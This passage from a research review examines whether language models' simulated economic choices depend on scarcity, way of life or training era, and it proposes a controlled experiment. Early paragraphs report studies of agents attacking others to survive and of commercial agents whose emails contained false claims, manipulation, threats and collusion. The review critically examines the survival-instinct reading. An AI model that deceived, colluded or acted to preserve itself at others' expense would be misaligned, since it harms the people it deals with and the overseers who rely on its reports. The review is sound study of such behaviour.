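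The researchers see this as evidence of a genuine survival instinct. But when they added one sentence telling the model it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. They argue that the drop supports their view because it suggests GPT-4o had not treated the original scenario as a game. The drop could equally mean that GPT-4o was playing a desperate character and the new sentence suggested a different one. The percentages also imply only six trials per condition, so attacks fell from five to one. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time.

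In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from the far side of a poison zone. GPT-4o followed the instruction in every trial when the path was safe, but in only a third when it was poisoned. The researchers take this as a sign that self-preservation can override a task. However, the models that walked into the poison advanced fewer than seven squares on average, about half as far as on the safe path, so they seem to have died before reaching the treasure. The models that refused to enter may have sensibly judged that the task was impossible.

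None of these studies ran the same world with and without a survival goal. The nearest comparisons suggest that instructions matter more than resources. In the exam-question economy, replacing the individual goal with the group goal raised the share of turns on which Gemma4-E4B donated from 0% to 29%, while halving the number of jobs changed no model's donation rate by more than six percentage points. In the study with the forbidden grid, the two directives about guilt and connection cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's use of the grid in the low condition from 36.0 times per run to 8.5. Tripling its starting power under the original prompt reduced that use only to 24.7 times per run.

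Commercial agents are more likely to have a profit goal than a survival goal. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, August 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between agents running competing vending-machine businesses. The agents, which came from 13 recent models, were told to run their business profitably and were told nothing about honesty or collusion. A classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts at collusion. False claims were the most common.

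When the sender was low on stock, the odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high. For a sender with a 12% chance of writing one, that would mean a rise to about 18%. Li and colleagues repeated the classification with judges from two other model families and found a similar overall rate and mix of types. This doesn't confirm the link with low stock, because judges can label different emails as misaligned and still produce similar overall rates.

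Even if the link between shortage and false statements is real, shortage may not have made the agents less honest. An agent with empty shelves has more reason to ask rivals for stock and to exaggerate its position, even if its attitude to lying has not changed. The researchers also did not choose which agents ran short, so agents that manage their businesses badly may both run short and make more false statements. Emptying some agents' shelves at random would help separate the effect of shortage from that of bad management.

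## Asking models to act as foragers or farmers, and how a direct test would be built

The simulated worlds differed in how much their agents had, but not in how their societies made a living. Era-based theories are about how a society makes its living, so a test of them has to vary that too. Researchers have come closest to such a test by asking models to answer as members of real foraging and farming societies.

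### Synthetic Hadza, Tsimané and Aché

*LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) built "synthetic cultural agents" for six small-scale societies. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. For each society, a program searched Google with questions such as "What characterizes the Hadza tribe?", copied the text of the top results and split it into passages. GPT-4 then used the ten most relevant passages to write a profile covering lifestyle, average age, economic system, kinship, social organisation, political ideologies, culture and values. Common sources included Wikipedia and National Geographic.

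The researchers gave the profile to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and had it play the dictator and ultimatum games as a representative member of the society. The stake was $10, described as worth a day's work. Each prompt proposed one split, from $0 to $10 in $1 steps, and the model answered yes or no rather than choosing an amount itself. The researchers tested every split 100 times with each agent. They report that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave comparable results.

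The table sets the answers beside the paper's own summary of fieldwork with real people. The last column covers offers of every size.

| Society | Way of life | Dictator agreed to give nothing | Average gift, field | Offer proposers agreed to most often | Most common offer, field | Refused offers of 10–30% | Refused offers, field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | Foraging | 7% | 20–30% | 60% | 30% | 77% | 24% |
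| Aché | Foraging | 3% | – | 60% | 50% | 73% | 0% |
| Tsimané | Foraging and gardening | 21% | 41% | 60–70% | 25% | 68% | 0% |
| Machiguenga | Small-scale farming | 20% | – | 60% | 15% | 54% | 5% |
| Orma | Herding | 11% | 40–50% | 60% | 30% | 72% | 4% |
| Yanomami | Foraging and gardening | 1% | – | 50–60% | – | 91% | – |

Across the six societies, the dictators accepted 178 of 6,600 proposed gifts, or under 3%. The synthetic Hadza refused almost regardless of the amount: they rejected giving nothing 93 times out of 100, giving half 98 times and giving everything 97 times. The wording of the question probably caused this. It said that an experimenter proposes you give "at most" a certain sum, so a "no" could mean that the sum is too large or too small.

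The synthetic Yanomami said yes only four times in 1,100, and only once to giving nothing. A purely selfish dictator would agree to give nothing every time, which counts against González Bonorino and colleagues' reading of the synthetic Yanomami as the closest to a purely selfish player.

The only answer with a clear meaning is agreeing to give nothing, and on that answer the model ranked the societies in the wrong order. The synthetic Tsimané agreed to give nothing three times as often as the synthetic Hadza, but in the field the Tsimané gave considerably more than the Hadza.

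The simulated proposers in the ultimatum game were too similar across groups and too generous. Nearly every group agreed most often to offer about 60% of the stake. The Machiguenga usually offered 15% in the field, but the simulated Machiguenga were the most willing of the six groups to offer half or slightly more.

The responder results come closest to supporting the paper's claim that the agents resemble real people. Of the five societies with field data, the Hadza refused the most offers, and so did the synthetic Hadza. But the synthetic Aché refused low offers almost as often, while the real Aché refused none. The paper also reports that the synthetic Hadza refused significantly more offers than the synthetic Tsimané, but its table gives a p-value of 0.21 for that comparison.

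### Whether the model inferred the values or read them

A model could in principle work out from the facts of foraging life, such as food that spoils and hunts that often fail, that sharing makes sense. That would be a striking result for Morris's theory, but this study can't show it because the researchers asked for profiles that covered values.

The answers seem to draw more on what has been written about each society than on inference. As responders, the synthetic Hadza turned down $6 out of $10 because taking more than the proposer would violate Hadza egalitarianism. Popular articles describe the Hadza as great sharers, while the low offers that real Hadza make to anonymous strangers are reported in the specialist literature, which a web profile could easily leave out. The two agents that most often agreed to give a stranger nothing were the Machiguenga and Tsimané, whom the paper's overview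 describes as cooperating mainly within the family.

*The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023) reports that a plain description of a cooperative or selfish attitude, with no mention of a culture, was also enough to make older GPT models act that way in a dictator game.

Researchers could separate the effects of livelihood and norms by writing one profile with only the livelihood and another with only the norms, then pairing each livelihood with the other group's norms. An agent that forages but has a farmer's respect for rank would show which part of the profile the model follows. Some real societies would also make good test cases, such as the fishing peoples of the Pacific Northwest, who were foragers but stored large amounts of salmon and had nobles and slaves. A model should predict inequality there if it reasons from livelihood, and sharing if it relies on the stereotype of the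 forager.

Abrams (2025), in *Literary characters and GPT-4*, varied the historical period instead of the livelihood. GPT-4 played the dictator game as 148 famous characters, from Shakespeare's time to the present. The share of selfish decisions fell from 50% for 17th-century characters to 19% for 21st-century ones. Literary history is a simpler explanation for this drop than the theories of Morris and Hanson, who would both expect the industrial era to look fairer. GPT-4 described the earlier characters as manipulative, ambitious and ruthless, which fits the villains of Jacobean tragedy but is little evidence about ordinary farmers of the time.

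### When a model does not express the values it is given

Even a profile that spells out someone's values may not make a model act like that person. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) took about 1,200 respondents from the World Values Survey and placed each on two scales that Inglehart helped to develop, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small Gemma-4-E4B then played these people in discussions of work and livelihood issues, such as limits on farmers' water use.

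An AI judge read each persona's first two conversations and placed the persona on the same scales. By the strict standard, the personas expressed their assigned values only 44% of the time with GPT-4o, 45% with Gemini and 32% with Gemma. Only 2% to 6% of personas drifted in later conversations. The figures depend on the judge, and the researchers treat them as approximate.

Personas with moderate values did worst. Many that started out traditional but balanced between survival and self-expression came to sound preoccupied with survival. The share of personas that were both traditional and focused on survival rose from 10% to 18% with GPT-4o and to 39% with Gemma. This matters a lot for an era experiment because these are roughly the values that Inglehart links to scarcity, and the models moved towards them without being told that anyone had become poorer. The topics may have contributed,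 since water limits and unemployment benefits are easily associated with worries about getting by.

Removing details such as age, job and religion raised faithfulness to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini. That comparison used only 82 personas, chosen to cover every combination of values evenly, so some of the improvement may come from the different mix of personas. Still, the result suggests that a detailed biography can make a model less faithful to the values a researcher wants to test.

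Forecasting how a group's values will change is a different skill. In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) had models predict the most common survey answers of 28 Chinese and 23 American groups, defined by sex, age, education and income. On Chinese groups, for questions that also appeared in training, Qwen3-14B scored about 60% without any history. It scored 71% after training on earlier surveys and with the group's previous answer in the prompt. Adding relevant news events raised that to 82%.

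The three methods compared do not include repeating the previous answer, which would be hard to beat where opinions barely change. The surveys also cover about ten years in two countries, and the main way people make a living did not change in either country in that time.

The score for Chinese groups was 67% with no news events in the prompt, but 50% with three random events in place of relevant ones. Irrelevant text isn't neutral, so it would be misleading for an experiment to compare a described world with a prompt that has no description.

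### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have now changed a model's upbringing, and not just its circumstances, by training it on nothing but old books and newspapers.

There are good reasons to think that a role prompt is a poor substitute for training on period text. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, note that telling a modern model to forget everything after a certain date does not reliably remove the later knowledge. Fine-tuning a modern model on period prose helps with style, but *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that human readers could still tell the output from real historical text. It tentatively concludes that simulating historical perspectives reliably may require training on period prose from the start.

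The most useful of the new models for this purpose is probably Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1931. Its makers also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same architecture and the same amount of computing. They released the twin for controlled comparisons, according to the model's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. Giving both models the same lotteries would be a fairly direct test of how training text affects their choices, and the two perform similarly on basic numeracy.

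The twins still differ in more than the period of their training text. Talkie's text comes from scanned pages full of transcription errors, and it covers different subjects than web text does. Talkie can also give some details of the Second World War, so later text got into its training data. The chat version is less suitable than the base model because its later training used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and Levine and colleagues accept that this gave it some modern habits.

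Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, went further to keep modern influence out. They trained their 7-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, on English text from 1700 to 1913. To teach it to answer questions, they used only answers built from the words of historical documents. The model is weak, and its best version correctly described and dated only 6% of the pre-1913 events in their test. They also warn that later social values could have leaked in, which is much harder to detect than a leaked fact.

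More historical models are becoming available. Ranke-4B is a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, which would let researchers look for gradual change. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840.

These models provide more evidence about industrial societies than about farming ones. Britain and the United States were industrial well before 1930. Poland before 1918 and China before 1840 were much closer to Morris's farming societies, but peasants wrote very little of the surviving text from either. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a post on the historian's blog resobscura, found that the characters Talkie invents were mostly physicians, journalists and gentlemen. Training on old text can recover the values of foragers only as literate outsiders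 described them.

A search found no study in which any of these models was given a lottery, delayed payment, sharing game or job offer. Yakura and colleagues had Talkie and GPT-5.5 judge whether contested situations were good or bad, but to study how 240 people reacted to the models' judgments. The search also found no study that varied the era or general level of abundance while measuring risk tolerance, patience, sharing and leisure together. It was not exhaustive, so such a study may exist.

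### A direct test

The experiment needs at least four worlds: a foraging camp, a farming village, a present-day town and a future city where machines produce almost everything. Including both foragers and farmers separates the effect of way of life from the effect of poverty. In each world, the person has either small or large savings, which gives eight combinations. Each description should cover how people get food, how much they have and how often supplies fail. It shouldn't mention values or give the person a goal, because the slot-machine study showed that the effect of a stated goal can easily be mistaken for an effect of wealth.

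Prizes have to be comparable across the worlds. One way is to pay in tokens that never spoil and always buy one person's food for a day.

| Preference | The choice | What the researcher varies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Some tokens for certain, or an even chance of 20 tokens | The certain amount, from 4 to 12 |
| Patience | 10 tokens today, or more in 30 days | The later amount |
| Sharing | Divide 20 tokens with a stranger who has the same savings | Nothing; the model names the gift |
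| Leisure | Keep a free day, or work for tokens | The pay |

For the risk question, an income effect can be calculated in advance. Someone with logarithmic utility and savings of W tokens should value the gamble at

√(W × (W + 20)) − W

which is 7.3 tokens if W is 10 and 9.95 tokens if W is 1,000. The formula has no term for how the neighbours live, so a forager and a city-dweller with equal savings should give the same answer. If they don't, something other than savings is affecting the choice.

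Abundance also changes what people can expect to receive later, which complicates the comparison. A poor person in the automated city might count on help, so she would be richer than someone with the same savings and no such help. The prompt therefore has to state what she will receive over the next year and keep that amount the same in every world. A second version should set prizes in days of local wages instead of days of food, because a day's food is worth little where food is almost free.

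At least one row of the risk question should offer a guaranteed 10 tokens, the same as the gamble's average payoff, so that a model can't choose by comparing averages. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that when newer models pick the option with the higher average payoff, they often consider little else in their written reasoning.

The control condition is a description of the same length about something irrelevant, such as the region's birds and weather. In separate conversations, each model should also say what it would choose in this world and what share of the people living there would choose each option. In a third conversation, it should say how people there get their food and how much the person described has saved, to check that it understood the description.

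Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the researcher would write the scene as an unfinished text and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible endings. Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it would show whether alignment training creates any response to the worlds. The researcher could use the same texts to test Talkie's base model and its twin.

Researchers should also report how many answers they discarded in each world. In their own games, Wang and colleagues kept asking until they had 100 valid answers for each scenario. That gives equal samples but removes the refusals, and a model might well refuse more often to keep food from a stranger during a famine.

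### What each result would mean

More than one of these patterns could appear in the same model.

| Pattern in the answers | View it favours |
|---|---|
| Choices change with savings by about the calculated amount, and are the same in every world | Stable preferences with an income effect |
| Foragers share more than farmers, whether they have small or large savings | Morris |
| People with larger savings share more, work less and become less willing to wait | Hanson |
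| People in the automated city are more willing to wait than people elsewhere with equal savings | Baumard |
| Talkie and its twin choose differently, and the gap is the same in every world | Inglehart, on the importance of upbringing |
| Rewording the question, or describing the birds, changes choices as much as changing the world does | Preferences as products of wording |
| Choices change from world to world in step with the model's forecasts for the people there | Preferences as products of role |

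Patience is the best evidence for or against Hanson's view, for the reasons given earlier. The last row is the hardest to interpret. A model with its own preferences could match its forecasts by coincidence in one world, but it is unlikely to do so in all eight combinations. A result that supported Morris would also be ambiguous if the forecasts matched it, because his book and Hanson's posts are probably in the training data.

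### How many wordings

Because repeated answers to one wording are not independent, thousands of answers to a few prompts can be worth surprisingly little. If there are n wordings with m answers each, and two answers to the same wording have a correlation of ρ, the data carry as much information as

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With 20 wordings, 50 answers each and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,000 / 25.5, or about 39. The table shows other ways to spend the same effort, with the 95% margin of error for an option that the model picks half the time.

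| Wordings | Answers to each | Total answers | Worth in independent answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 33 | ±17 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 39 | ±16 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 333 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±3 points |

Going from 5 to 50 answers per wording adds almost no information, and with 20 wordings, no number of repeats could provide more than the equivalent of 40 independent answers. Treating the 1,000 answers in the second row as independent would give a margin of 3 points when the real one is 16. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. If a model always answers a given wording the same way, the correlation is 1, and any number of answers to 20 wordings is equivalent to 20 independent answers.

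The synthetic cultural agents are an extreme case, since each society had only one profile and each split had only one wording. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, 100 of them carry about as much information as two independent answers. The very small p-values in that study are therefore evidence that GPT-3.5 responded differently to six particular texts, which is much weaker than evidence that it responded differently to six ways of life. Several independently written profiles for each society would have helped more than any number of repeats.

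Using the same 200 wordings in every world would make the comparisons more precise than the table shows, because the effect of a wording that favours the gamble everywhere cancels out when the researcher subtracts one world's results from another's. Eight combinations, four tasks, 200 wordings and five answers to each wording make 32,000 answers per model for a single version of each choice. Including the forecasts would double that number.
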